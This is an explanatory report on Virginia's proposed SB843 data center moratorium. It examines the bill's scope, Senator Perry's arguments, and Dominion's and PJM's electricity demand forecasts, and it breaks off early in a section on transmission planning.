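# The grid, transmission and electricity-bill case for Virginia's SB843 data center moratorium

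## What would SB843 do, and what case did Senator Perry make for it?

Virginia's Senate Bill 843 (SB843) would stop local and state government from approving new data centers for three years, from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2030. Russet Perry, a Democratic state senator from Loudoun County, northwest of Washington, D.C., wrote the bill. She released a draft on October 13, 2026 and filed the bill jointly with Danica Roem, a Democratic senator from neighboring Prince William County. The General Assembly, Virginia's legislature, can take it up in the session that begins in January 2027.

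A data center is a large, warehouse-like building full of computers and networking equipment that store and process data. Online services and AI systems run on these machines, which draw power day and night. Virginia has more than 400 data centers in operation and about 280 planned or proposed, according to Heckt (2026), in *In Hanover County, environmental groups rally for statewide data center moratorium*. Perry's district includes part of Loudoun that Thompson (2026), in *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*, calls "data center alley". The area has the world's largest concentration of data centers, according to Radio IQ's *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia's data center growth* (2025). The industry brings in billions of dollars in state and local revenue, so her constituents see both the largest benefits and the most construction.

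### What the bill would stop

SB843 works by withholding approvals. At the local level, Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026) lists four kinds of application that counties, cities and towns could no longer approve for a data center:

- a rezoning, which changes what an owner may build on a piece of land;
- a special exception, which lets an owner put land to a use that the zoning rules allow only case by case;
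- a special use permit, which does much the same job under another name;
- a site plan, the detailed drawing of buildings, roads and drainage that local officials check before construction starts.

*State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) adds the "plan of development", which is what some Virginia localities call a site plan.

Including site plans on this list gives the bill most of its reach. Virginia localities allow some data centers "by right", meaning that the zoning already permits them and the owner needs no vote from elected officials. Heckt describes a by-right hyperscale data center (the very large kind that the biggest technology companies use) in Hanover County, north of Richmond, that went ahead without a public hearing. A pause on only rezonings and special permits would not have covered that project. SB843 would cover similar projects in the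 future because by-right projects still need site plans.

The state-level wording is broader. Potomac Local News reports that the state could not issue any permit, certificate, registration, license or other approval to develop or site a data center. The ban would also cover electric distribution service (delivery over local lines), interconnection (the hook-up to the grid), on-site generation (power plants or generators on the data center's own land) and related services. The two most important agencies here are the State Corporation Commission (SCC), which regulates Virginia's electric utilities, and the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues, among other things, air permits for the diesel generators that data centers keep for blackouts. According to Scott, the ban would also apply to every other state agency.

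The bill would also hold up distribution lines, on-site power and related energy projects that "solely serve" data centers, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). Much of the equipment in dispute also serves other customers. A high-voltage line may feed a data center campus and also strengthen the supply to a nearby town, and a new gas-fired plant sends its power into a grid that everyone shares. A utility could reasonably argue that the SCC could still approve both. Krishnan (2026), in *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*, summarizes the bill as covering "related energy infrastructure", which sounds broader than "solely" allows.

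Neither Potomac Local News nor Scott mentions an exemption for data centers that already hold some approvals. Neither describes a halt to construction or operation, so a developer with every permit by June 30, 2027 could keep building. But a developer with a rezoning and no site plan, or a site plan and no air permit for its generators, would have to wait until 2030 unless the bill makes an exception. Large campuses are built in phases over many years, so the treatment of partly approved projects could affect a great deal of planned capacity.

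The definition of "data center" matters for a similar reason, but neither of the two accounts gives it. A narrow definition would cover only commercial sites, while a loose one might also include a hospital's or university's computer building. An earlier, separate moratorium bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026), took its definition from the state tax code, but SB843 could use a different one.

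In early December 2026, SB843 is still waiting for its first hearing. Heckt gives January 13, 2027 as the opening day of the regular session, and no committee can vote on the bill before then. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Governor Abigail Spanberger, whose own data center plan includes no full moratorium, would have to sign it or let it become law. Several other moratorium bills are also waiting, and the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, opposes any statewide pause. The moratorium would start on July 1, the usual date for laws from a regular session to take effect in Virginia, so localities and agencies could keep approving projects for more than eight months after the draft's release.

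### Perry's argument

Perry made her case in a two-sentence statement, which Potomac Local News printed in full. She said the industry has grown "unchecked and without guardrails for years" while "families face rising electric bills" and "massive transmission lines" threaten homes, schools, churches and farms. She argued that Virginia should not approve more data centers "when we can't even manage the ones already built". Heckt reports that she also said a pause would give the state time to write rules that protect communities and ratepayers, the customers who pay a utility's regulated rates.

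Perry made a similar complaint about guardrails in January 2025, when she and legislators from both parties presented a set of data center bills in Richmond. According to Radio IQ, she said they had not come to discuss reform "because there are no laws to reform". That was nearly right. Virginia did have a law that dealt with data centers, but it was a tax break meant to attract them, and two of her Democratic colleagues wanted to attach energy-efficiency standards to it. State law had no rules on how much power the buildings could use or where they could go. Her description was less accurate by October 2026, because in November 2025 the SCC had approved a separate rate class, GS-5, for the very large customers of Dominion Energy, the state's biggest electric utility. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, told Heckt that the reforms under way at the SCC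 were "slow" and "incomplete", which is a more defensible complaint than saying there are no guardrails at all.

Perry said that the industry grew while families faced rising electric bills, but this wording doesn't say that one caused the other. Bills can rise for many reasons, including fuel prices, storm repairs and the replacement of old equipment. Her claim supports a moratorium only if data centers cause a meaningful part of the increase and approving fewer of them would slow it. Perry plainly believes that data centers cause a meaningful part of the increase, and her earlier bills show that she also thought the SCC should investigate whether they do.

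The claim about transmission lines is about land as much as money, since a line can cross a family's farm without adding to its bill. Michael Webert, a Republican delegate who worked with Perry on the 2025 bills, told Radio IQ about a large planned facility in his rural district that was likely to need high-capacity power lines his constituents did not want. He worried that they would "inherit a lot of infrastructure" because of someone else's demand for energy. Here too, data centers may not be the cause of a given line, because utilities also build lines to replace old ones and to keep the wider network stable.

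Her last claim, that the state cannot manage the data centers it has, is the hardest to test. It could mean that regulators lack the staff or legal powers to deal with noise, generator fumes, water use and electricity costs, or that the grid is near its limits. Either reading gives a reason to be careful about adding more. But a bar on new approvals would not by itself fix problems at data centers already running, and their neighbors would depend on whatever rules the state wrote during the three years.

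### From a cost study to a pause

Before she proposed a moratorium, Perry's main bill in the 2025 session, SB 960, addressed how utilities divide their costs among customers. It would not have slowed data center construction. Utilities sort customers into classes, such as households, shops and factories, and divide their costs among the classes before setting rates. If one class pays less than it costs to serve, the others make up the difference. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 960* (2025) would have required the SCC to determine whether the existing division made other customers "unreasonably subsidize" data centers. If it did, the commission would have had to write rules to "eliminate or minimize" the subsidy, Cardinal News reported in March 2025.

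SB 960 passed the Senate on February 4, 2025 and the House of Delegates on February 18, according to FastDemocracy's *Electric utilities; data center cost allocation* (2025). Because the two chambers had passed different versions, a conference committee of members from both had to settle on one. By then, amendments had made SB 960 identical to a House bill from Delegate Irene Shin, a Fairfax County Democrat, and Perry pointed out to Cardinal News that the words "data center" had been removed from both. Under the amended bills, the SCC would check whether utilities had classified their customers reasonably and could "consider creating" new classes, which it already had the power to do. Perry said she would not put her name to language that "restated current law". She let her own bill die on February 22, and Shin's version passed.

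Bill Stanley, a Republican senator from Franklin County, agreed that ordinary customers should not pay for data centers' lines and substations, but voted against both bills because he could not see how the SCC would decide what a "reasonable" customer class was. The difficulty is real because much of the grid serves many customers at once, and any rule for dividing its cost involves judgment.

Perry tried again in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 339. According to the Fredericksburg Free Press, it would have directed the SCC to examine whether households were unfairly paying for high-voltage lines that mainly supply data centers and other very large users. She wanted the commission to do this before the major utilities' next rate cases, in which it reviews what they may charge. The bill would not have required any change in how those costs are divided. The Virginia Conservation Network's *Bill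 of the Day* lists it as defeated.

Before SB843, Perry had twice asked the legislature to order an inquiry into costs, but she did not get one in the form she wanted. After the 2025 session, in which only four of about 20 data center bills survived, she told Cardinal News that "we didn't do nearly enough". Her frustration helps explain why she turned to a stronger measure, though it is not evidence about electricity bills or power lines. In January 2025, Radio IQ found few lawmakers who wanted to keep data centers out of their districts altogether, and named Roem, Perry's co-sponsor on SB843, as the exception. Roem also wanted to repeal the industry's tax breaks.

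### Power, peaks and wires

Perry's claims about bills and power lines depend on some basic facts about electricity, starting with the difference between power and energy. Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. A kilowatt is 1,000 watts, a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A heater that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill.

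A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 73 million kilowatt-hours a month. That is as much as 73,000 homes using 1,000 kilowatt-hours each, a common benchmark for a typical Virginia bill. In 2025, legislators chose 100 MW as the threshold for bills on site assessments of big power users. Some campuses are ten times as large. Josh Thomas, a Democratic delegate from Prince William County, told Cardinal News that two projects planned there would each need about a gigawatt, which he compared with the nuclear plant at Lake Anna. That plant has two reactors of a little under a gigawatt each, so one of these projects would take roughly the output of one reactor.

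Comparisons with homes can mislead, however, because the grid has to meet peak demand as well as average demand. Peak demand is the highest power draw on a system over some period, and in Virginia it tends to come on very hot afternoons or very cold mornings. On a freezing January morning, houses with electric heat may all draw several times their average at the same time. The data center still draws 100 MW, so at that hour it is equivalent to far fewer than 73,000 homes. But it adds that 100 MW to every peak, summer or winter, unless the operator agrees to cut back or switches to its own generators.

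Peaks matter because utilities cannot yet cheaply store enough electricity to supply a whole state for long periods. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, or the grid's frequency drifts and equipment starts to shut itself off. Grid planners therefore want enough power plants to meet the expected peak, plus a reserve for breakdowns and forecasting errors, and enough wires to carry the power to customers. A new customer that adds to the peak can require new equipment even if the system has plenty of spare power on a mild April night.

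Electricity from a power plant passes through a transformer that raises its voltage, the pressure that pushes current through a wire. It then travels long distances on transmission lines, the ones on tall steel towers. Dominion runs many of its lines at 230,000 or 500,000 volts. At a substation near the customers, transformers lower the voltage, and distribution lines on wooden poles or under the street carry the power into neighborhoods. A last transformer near the house lowers it to the 120 and 240 volts that appliances use.

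The high voltage is there to save energy. The power that a line carries is, roughly, voltage times current:

P = V × I

The power that the wire wastes as heat depends on its resistance, R, and on the square of the current:

loss = I² × R

Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter. A 500,000-volt line therefore wastes about a fifth as much as a 230,000-volt line with the same wire and load. One higher-voltage line can also carry as much power as several lower-voltage lines, but it needs taller towers and a wider strip of cleared land. A large data center usually has its own substation, fed directly from the transmission network, so a single new data center can be the reason for a new high-voltage line through a community.

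### Who decides what

No single body in Virginia decides whether the grid can take another data center.

Dominion Energy Virginia serves most of the state's data centers. It owns power plants, transmission lines and local wires, forecasts its customers' demand, and proposes what to build and what to charge. It also has a duty to serve, which means that, with limited exceptions, it cannot turn away a customer in its territory for wanting a lot of power. It can, however, make the customer wait while it builds the necessary equipment. Appalachian Power has the same role in the southwest of the state.

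Electric cooperatives are nonprofit utilities owned by their customers, who elect the board. Several supply data centers. One is the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which serves parts of Loudoun and Prince William. Cooperatives mostly run distribution lines and buy their power wholesale, and many rely on Dominion's transmission lines to deliver it. The SCC regulates their rates less strictly than Dominion's.

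PJM Interconnection (PJM) operates the grid across 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia, but owns no power plants or transmission lines. It tells power plants when to run, operates the markets that set wholesale prices, forecasts demand, and identifies where the region needs new transmission. It also holds the capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in a future year. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates PJM, and Virginia's legislature cannot give PJM orders.

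The General Assembly elects the SCC's three members. The SCC approves the rates Dominion charges its customers, the power plants Dominion wants to build, and the need and route for large transmission lines. It does not control PJM's wholesale prices. Counties, cities and towns decide where data centers may go.

| Body | What it decides | What SB843 would change |
|---|---|---|
| Counties, cities and towns | Zoning, special permits and site plans | No approvals for data centers for three years |
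| SCC | Utility rates, power plants, large transmission lines | No approvals for data center projects, or for energy projects that solely serve them |
| DEQ | Environmental permits, including those for backup generators | No permits for data center projects |
| Dominion and the cooperatives | What to propose, when and how to connect customers | No direct order in the reported terms, but fewer approvals to build on |
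| PJM | Running the grid, wholesale markets, regional transmission planning | Nothing |

SB843's effect on utilities is legally uncertain. A utility ordinarily connects customers under general terms that the SCC has already approved, without a separate state order for each building. If SB843 bars only new state approvals, a utility may still be able to connect a data center that has its site plan and air permit before July 2027 and needs no new high-voltage line. But if a court read the words "distribution service" and "interconnection" as a ban on the connection itself, the finished building would have no power until 2030.

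In January 2025, Thomas told Radio IQ that localities control land and that his own had just approved a one-gigawatt project, but that the agencies were not talking to one another and there was "no adult in the room". A year later, in Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026), he proposed that the SCC take that role by checking PJM's forecast of Virginia's demand against the state's long-term plans. Currently, a county board can approve a data center with land use and tax revenue in mind, and its approval triggers a utility's duty to serve the project. The plants and lines that follow may be several counties away. SB843 would apply at the county's vote, before that duty arises.

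## How much electricity do Virginia's data centers use, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

Data centers use more than a fifth of Virginia's electricity. Virginia is the only state where their share is that high, according to Blanford's *Powering Intelligence*, a brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research nonprofit whose members include most large US utilities. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, wrote in a January letter to PJM that data center customers contributed 4 GW to the 2025 peak. He added that Virginia's data center market is larger than the next five US markets combined.

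The 4 GW leaves out the cooperatives. PJM's planning zone for Dominion includes both Dominion's customers and those of the cooperatives that depend on its transmission lines. In its report on the accuracy of demand forecasts, PJM (2026) put the zone's data center demand at 5,563 MW at the July 2025 peak. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026) puts the zone's highest demand that summer at 23,905 MW. Data centers therefore made up roughly 23% of the peak.

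Most of this growth is recent. Utilities count data centers as commercial customers, and Virginia's commercial electricity sales rose by nearly 30 million megawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025, faster than in any state except Texas. That is an average of about 3.4 GW of extra demand. EIA attributes the growth mainly to data centers, and partly to electric vehicles and buildings that switched to electric heating. A presentation on Dominion's methods, *Data Center Forecasting*, lists the utility's metered data center demand as 462 MW in 2013, 1,421 MW in 2019 and about 3,500 MW in 2024.

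Peak demand in the Dominion zone has risen too. The summer peak in 2025 was 23% higher than in 2019, and the winter peak in 2025–26, at 25,413 MW, was 45% higher than six years before. Of the 50 hours with the highest demand between 2019 and 2025, 47 came in the last two years. Data centers could account for most of the summer increase of about 4.5 GW. They can't account for all of the winter increase of nearly 8 GW, because that is more than every data center in the zone drew in July 2025. Senator Perry is right that data centers put pressure on the grid, but colder weather and electric heating must have contributed to the winter increase.

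### What 54.9 GW of contracts means

News reports about Virginia's future demand most often cite Dominion's contracted capacity, the power it has agreed, at some stage of contract, to supply to data centers. Dominion's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, told investors on October 30, 2026, that this had reached 54.9 GW (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*). That is more than twice the zone's winter peak. JoJack (2026), in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*, reported an even larger total, nearly three times the utility's all-time peak.

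Dominion's total combines three kinds of contract that commit the customer to very different degrees. Blackwell gave the terms of each and the capacity it covered in July 2025, when the total was 47 GW.

| Contract | What the customer does | What happens if the customer drops out | Capacity, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter of authorization (ELOA) | Secures a site, submits an engineered site plan and pays a $250,000 deposit for a study | It has no duty to go ahead | 30.1 GW |
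| Construction letter of authorization (CLOA) | Agrees to cover Dominion's spending on the project and pays deposits on equipment with long delivery times | It repays what Dominion has invested | 7.1 GW |
| Electric service agreement (ESA) | Agrees to a contracted capacity, posts collateral and joins a rate class | It still owes guaranteed payments | 9.8 GW |

A project normally goes through the stages in the table in order. Dominion's engineers take 9 to 12 months to work out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could flow. The customer then has 90 days to ask for a construction letter and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. Once the customer signs, Dominion reserves capacity for the site. Dominion refunds the equipment deposits when the power goes on, typically three years after it orders the equipment. A data center must have an ESA before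 it can get a meter.

The engineering letters are the least reliable part of the total. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $30 billion to build, according to *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter to PJM from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers. A $250,000 deposit is less than a thousandth of one percent of that, so a developer can afford studies for several sites and build on only one.

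The capacity under firmer contracts has also grown. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that construction letters rose from 5.2 GW in December 2024 to 9 GW by the following autumn. ESAs covered about 10.4 GW by the May 2026 earnings call (MarketBeat, 2026) and more than 12 GW by the end of October. About 43 GW of the 54.9 GW is still under engineering or construction letters. In July 2025, engineering letters covered four-fifths of the capacity that did not yet have an ESA.

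Even an ESA is a poor guide to how much power a customer will draw in a given year. Dominion's customers held ESAs for 9.8 GW in July 2025 but drew only 4 GW at the 2025 peak, about 40%. Operators fill a new building with computers over several years, and many contract for more capacity than they ever use, to leave a margin for hot days and growth. Blackwell also distinguished capacity from demand. Dominion forecast 16.6 GW of demand from its own data center customers by 2046, about a third of the 47 GW then under contract.

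### From contracts to a forecast

To reach that 16.6 GW, Dominion's staff start from meter readings that go back to 2013, rather than adding up contracts and discounting them. They model the seven largest or fastest-growing data center customers one at a time and group the other 45 or so into an eighth segment. For each segment, they run three statistical models and choose the one that best fits past growth and what they know of the customers' plans. The eight results together make a "High" scenario. The staff then run four models on the industry as a whole and pick one as the "Low" scenario. Dominion sends PJM the average of High and Low.

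Contracts serve only as a final check on the forecast, and the check is weaker than it looks. Blackwell compared the forecast with the capacity under ESAs and construction letters, 16.9 GW in July 2025, and concluded that these contracts supported the forecast through 2045. But the forecast is for demand, which can be lower than contracted capacity. If customers draw 70% of what they contract for, 16.9 GW of contracts would produce a peak of 11.8 GW, and Dominion would need nearly 24 GW of firm contracts to reach its 2046 figure. It has two decades to sign them and has signed more since July 2025, so this is no reason to reject the forecast for the next few years. The forecast for later years depends on customers who have not yet committed.

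The cooperatives do start their forecasts from individual projects. According to Mooney (2025), *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative assumes that a data center takes four years on average to go from first power to full demand, and then draws about 70% of the capacity it requested. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, which supplies power to smaller cooperatives, assumes about 73% and has data to support that figure.

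Each utility sends its figure to PJM as a "large load adjustment", a request to add demand that PJM's ordinary model would miss. That model is a regression, a statistical fit of past demand to weather, the economy, appliance efficiency and similar factors. It works well for large numbers of households whose habits change slowly, but it can't account for individual projects such as a one-gigawatt campus that a company plans to open in 2029. PJM asks for adjustments in July, receives them in September, reviews them through the autumn and publishes its forecast around January.

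For the 2026 forecast, PJM applied stricter rules than before:

1. It sorted projects into "firm" ones, with a service agreement or a construction commitment, and "non-firm" ones. Only firm projects count in the forecast for its capacity auction.
2. It assumed that a data center takes at least 36 months to reach full demand.
3. It assumed that a data center uses 70% of its final capacity, unless the utility had evidence for another figure.
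4. In most zones it counted non-firm projects as zero before 2030 and at half their size from then on, unless the utility had already halved them.
5. It compared the total with national projections of data center growth, and cut non-firm projects further where the total was too high to fit.

PJM treated Dominion's whole request as firm because the request was no larger than the demand of projects with signed commitments. It also accepted Dominion's assumptions about ramp-up and use because meter data supported them. PJM applied the discounts to the cooperatives' non-firm projects.

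The last step is to add the accepted requests to the ordinary forecast without double counting. Existing data centers are already part of past demand, so a model fitted to that demand would project some of their growth. PJM's staff therefore subtract data centers from the history, forecast everything else, and then add the full demand from existing and new data centers. PJM also publishes a smaller figure, the amount by which data center demand exceeds what the model would have projected anyway. *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a total of 550 MW in the final year appears as 310 MW on this narrower measure. Two PJM figures for the same year can therefore be consistent but differ by almost half, because they measure different things.

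### PJM's 2026 forecast

PJM's *2025 Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026) gives the full figures, including existing load. The 2025 row below uses data that utilities reported for July of that year, and some zones reported none.

| Year | Data center and other large load at summer peak, Dominion zone | All of PJM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 5,563 MW | 8,167 MW |
| 2026 | 7,066 MW | 11,479 MW |
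| 2028 | 10,615 MW | 21,290 MW |
| 2030 | 13,896 MW | 38,815 MW |
| 2035 | 22,426 MW | 68,977 MW |
| 2045 | 35,010 MW | 86,511 MW |

On these figures, data center demand in the Dominion zone would grow by 20% a year, reaching two and a half times its 2025 level in 2030. Utility Dive gives the same growth rate for Dominion's data center demand over the past ten years. In megawatts, though, growth would accelerate sharply. The zone would add about 1.7 GW a year, while commercial demand across the whole state grew by less than 0.6 GW a year from 2019 to 2025.

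The cooperatives, whose rates the SCC supervises less closely, would also serve a growing share of the demand. Dominion's customers accounted for about 4 GW of the zone's 5.6 GW of data center demand in 2025. Dominion expects the data centers it serves to draw 16.6 GW by the mid-2040s, less than half of PJM's forecast for the zone.

PJM's January load forecast (2026), which covers households, shops and factories as well as data centers, expected the Dominion zone's summer peak to grow by 5.4% a year over ten years and 4.1% a year over twenty. Winter growth is slightly slower, at 5.1% and 3.9%. The summer peak would be about 1.7 times as high after ten years and 2.2 times as high after twenty. Both are well below the "tripling of the system" that Chris Miller, president of the Piedmont Environmental Council, warned of during the 2026 legislative session (Seltzer, *Data center regulation was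 a hot topic in General Assembly*).

A year earlier, PJM had expected the zone to grow by 6.3% a year over ten years. In the new forecast, it also cut its near-term figures for the whole region, by 1.6% for summer 2026 and 2.6% for summer 2028. PJM attributed the cuts to the new rules for data center requests, a weaker outlook for electric vehicles, and revised economic data. After 2032, the new forecast for the region is higher than the old one. For 2040 it is 7.8% higher, or about 18,600 MW, according to *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026).

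EPRI (2026) used a different method, counting projects under construction and in planning and estimating how many would be running by 2030. In its low scenario, companies finish most of what is under construction and a quarter of the projects in advanced planning. In the medium scenario, they finish everything under construction, three-quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. Across the low, medium and high scenarios, data centers would use between 39% and 57% of Virginia's electricity in 2030.

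A rough calculation puts PJM's forecast in the lower half of EPRI's range. If data centers use between 20% and 25% of the state's electricity now, their demand grows two and a half times by 2030, and everyone else's stays the same, their share would be between 38% and 45%. The comparison is only rough because the Dominion zone and the state have different borders. For the share to reach 57%, data center demand would have to grow at least fourfold in about five years.

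### One set of contracts, two peaks

Much of the uncertainty lies in ramp-up and use, and a small example shows how much they matter. Suppose that data centers sign firm contracts for 10 GW and that all of them switch on at the start of the same year. If demand rises in equal steps, the peak after *t* years is

peak = contracted capacity × share used × (*t* ÷ ramp-up years)

until the ramp-up is complete, when the last term stays at 1.

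One planner uses PJM's defaults of a three-year ramp-up and 70% use, while another assumes five years and 50%. The second planner's assumptions are both realistic. Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM, used ramp-ups of five or eight years in its own requests, and Dominion's connected customers reached only 40% use in 2025.

| Years after switch-on | Three-year ramp-up, 70% use | Five-year ramp-up, 50% use |
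|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 GW | 1 GW |
| 2 | 4.7 GW | 2 GW |
| 3 | 7 GW | 3 GW |
| 4 | 7 GW | 4 GW |
| 5 | 7 GW | 5 GW |

After three years the two planners' forecasts are 4 GW apart, as much as all of Dominion's data centers drew at the 2025 peak. The planners agree about every contract, and neither assumes any project will fail. If Virginia builds for 7 GW and only 3 GW arrives, it will have power plants and lines that are partly idle for years, but if it builds too little it will have a shortage.

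The difference in ramp-up disappears once both groups of buildings fill, leaving a permanent difference in use. The evidence on use favors PJM's 70% over the lower figure, at least for mature sites. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative had data to support its 73%, and PJM accepted a rate higher than its default from American Electric Power, an Ohio-based utility, after seeing its records. Dominion's 40% is low partly because so many of its customers' buildings are new. In the late 2020s, when the moratorium would be in force, ramp-up speed could matter as much as the number of projects.

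### The record so far

Forecasts have mostly been too low. In January 2024, PJM raised its ten-year forecast of summer peak growth from 0.4% a year to 1.7% (Howland, *PJM Triples Annual Load Growth Forecast to 2.4%*; the 2.4% in the title is for total energy). It raised the figure to 3.1% in its 2025 forecast and 3.6% in its 2026 forecast. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) also gives a national range for 2030 that is about 60% above the one EPRI published in 2024.

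Virginia's planners expected demand to grow by about 1% a year, but five years later they expected 5% or 6%, according to Virginia Business. At 1% a year, the Dominion zone's summer peak would have risen by about 6% between 2019 and 2025, but it rose by 23%. Weather affects any single year's peak but is unlikely to explain a gap that large, especially when so many of the zone's highest-demand hours fell in the last two years.

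PJM's accuracy report provides a more direct test of its forecasts. In the forecast it published at the start of 2025, PJM expected data centers in the Dominion zone to draw 4,970 MW that July. They drew 5,563 MW, 12% more, even though Virginia is the market with the longest record and the best data. PJM's forecasts were slightly high in American Electric Power's zone, where it expected 1,761 MW and data centers drew 1,726 MW, and in New Jersey's largest zone.

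This is strong evidence that PJM was not exaggerating Virginia's demand in 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2030, because the test covers only about six months, when nearly all the relevant buildings were already standing. Upward revisions don't prove that the newest forecast is right either, because forecasters who have been too low several times may overcorrect. The forecasts also still change a lot from year to year. Utility Dive reported that PJM's 2026 forecast for the 2031 summer peak was 27% higher than its 2025 forecast for the zone around Dayton, Ohio, and 10.4% lower for American Electric Power's zone.

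Dominion's data center demand rose by nearly 500 MW in 2021, by 416 MW in 2023 and by less than that in 2024, according to *Data Center Forecasting*. Those figures don't quite fit Blackwell's statement that the company expects data centers to keep growing "at an increasing rate," as they have since 2013. A shortage of power lines may have caused the slowdown. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel quotes a passage in which Fermi, the developer of a huge campus in Texas, told investors that "utility moratoriums" and a lack of power had held back construction in northern Virginia. Fermi had an obvious interest in describing Virginia as full, but if it was right, demand growth could speed up again as new lines open.

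### Could the forecasts be too high?

The Maryland office made the most detailed case for doubt in October 2025, while PJM was still reviewing requests. Utilities across the region had asked PJM to allow for about 32 GW of large loads in 2028 and 60 GW in 2030. The office pointed out that national forecasts put growth for the entire country at around 50 GW by 2030. It also calculated that 32 GW of data centers would cost about $1 trillion, while the biggest technology companies planned to spend $325 billion on data centers across the United States in a year. Building PJM's share alone would take all of that spending for about three years.

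The office was right that the requests were implausible, and PJM's final forecast cut them heavily, to about 21 GW in 2028 and 39 GW in 2030, including existing data centers. The office's method for judging how much of the national total the region could attract was weaker. It used PJM's share of the US population, about a fifth, but PJM estimates that its region already has about 40% of the country's data centers. After reviewing outside projections, PJM concluded that the region could see up to about 30 GW of growth between 2025 and 2030. Its final forecast implies slightly more than that, so the forecast will be too high if growth falls well short of the most PJM thought the national market could supply.

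Duplicate requests inflate the early stages most. A company that wants one campus may ask several utilities for power and go with whichever can deliver first, so each utility reports the same project. Dominion bases its forecast on meter readings, so a duplicate in its engineering queue adds to the 54.9 GW but hardly affects the forecast it gives PJM. The cooperatives' forecasts are more exposed to duplicates after 2030, when PJM counts some of their non-firm projects. New minimum charges for very large customers make it more expensive to reserve power speculatively.

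Shortages of chips, transformers and other equipment are more likely to delay demand than to remove it. A developer who has signed a construction letter and paid deposits has good reason to wait for a late delivery. But a two-year delay across many projects would make a 2030 forecast badly wrong even if every building eventually opened. The Maryland office asked PJM to set milestones that a project must meet before it connects to the grid, including the ability to obtain enough hardware.

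Efficiency is a less convincing reason to doubt the forecast. The office cited research that found the leading AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and argued that this and more flexible operation could reduce how much electricity data centers need. But chips also improved from 2013 to 2024, and Dominion's data center demand still grew more than sevenfold because companies used the efficiency gains to do more computing. Efficiency would lower the forecast only if it improved faster than demand for computing grew, which hasn't happened yet.

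Location is a greater risk to Virginia's forecast. Training an AI model doesn't require a site close to its users, so companies can put that work wherever they can get land and power. PJM has allowed for some of this, and expects the Dominion zone's share of the region's reported data center load to fall from 68% in 2025 to 36% in 2030 as Ohio, Illinois and Pennsylvania grow faster. If companies move more work to Texas and the West than PJM expects, Virginia's data center load would be lower than forecast.

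Utilities also have a financial interest in high forecasts. A regulated utility earns a profit on the money it invests in plants and wires, and a high forecast helps it justify more investment. Dominion's utilities in Virginia and South Carolina plan to spend about $65 billion through 2030, 45% of it on transmission and distribution. PJM's review gives some protection, but PJM largely accepted Dominion's figures for the company's data centers. Dominion Energy's *Will the Company be providing detailed input on the PJM forecast* explains that the SCC directs Dominion to use a forecast derived from PJM's in its long-range resource plan. The state's outside check on Dominion's forecast therefore rests partly on Dominion's own work.

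Dominion has shown little sign so far of abusing this position. Its forecast is far below its contracted capacity, and PJM's figure for the zone in 2025 turned out to be too low. For the first years of the proposed moratorium, the forecasts rest mainly on customers who would lose money by walking away. If those forecasts prove much too high, the cause would probably be slow construction or slow ramp-up. The forecasts for 2035 rest much more on projects that no company has firmly agreed to build, so the 22 GW for that year is better read as one plausible outcome than as a commitment the grid has to meet.

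PJM is due to publish its 2027 forecast around the time the General Assembly meets in January. Utilities had to submit their large load adjustment requests in September 2026, this time with more detail about each project's ownership, site control, permits and financial commitments (Mooney, 2026, *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline*). State regulators can comment on the requests, and PJM has added an independent forecast of data center growth (Mooney, 2026, *Inputs and Modeling*). In June, PJM (2026) also proposed that utilities ask their customers about duplicate requests, and that an outside reviewer help it produce several scenarios. A range of scenarios would be more useful to legislators deciding on SB843 than one number for each year.

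## Which new transmission lines are being built, and are data centers the reason?

Data centers are the main reason utilities plan to build big transmission lines into Northern Virginia. Utilities usually cite reliability, which is also true. The region needs new lines when PJM's grid model shows that forecast demand would overload existing ones, and data centers account for nearly all of the forecast growth in peak demand in the Dominion zone.

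### From a forecast to a line

PJM tests its grid against future peak demand every year for its Regional Transmission Expansion Plan. Engineers use load flow modeling to calculate how much power each line would carry at that peak. Then they remove one piece of equipment at a time from the model, as if it had failed, and check whether the rest can carry the load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for this test. Planners call a failed test a violation, though the overload is only a forecast.

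Planners may want a new line in a place that has never had a blackout, because an existing line could fail. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, feed an area whose demand peaks at 1,600 MW. At the peak, each carries 800 MW. If a storm then takes out one line, the other has to carry all 1,600 MW, 60% more than its limit, and could overheat and fail too unless operators quickly cut off some customers. With a third line, the remaining two would carry 800 MW each, though power doesn't divide so evenly in a real network.

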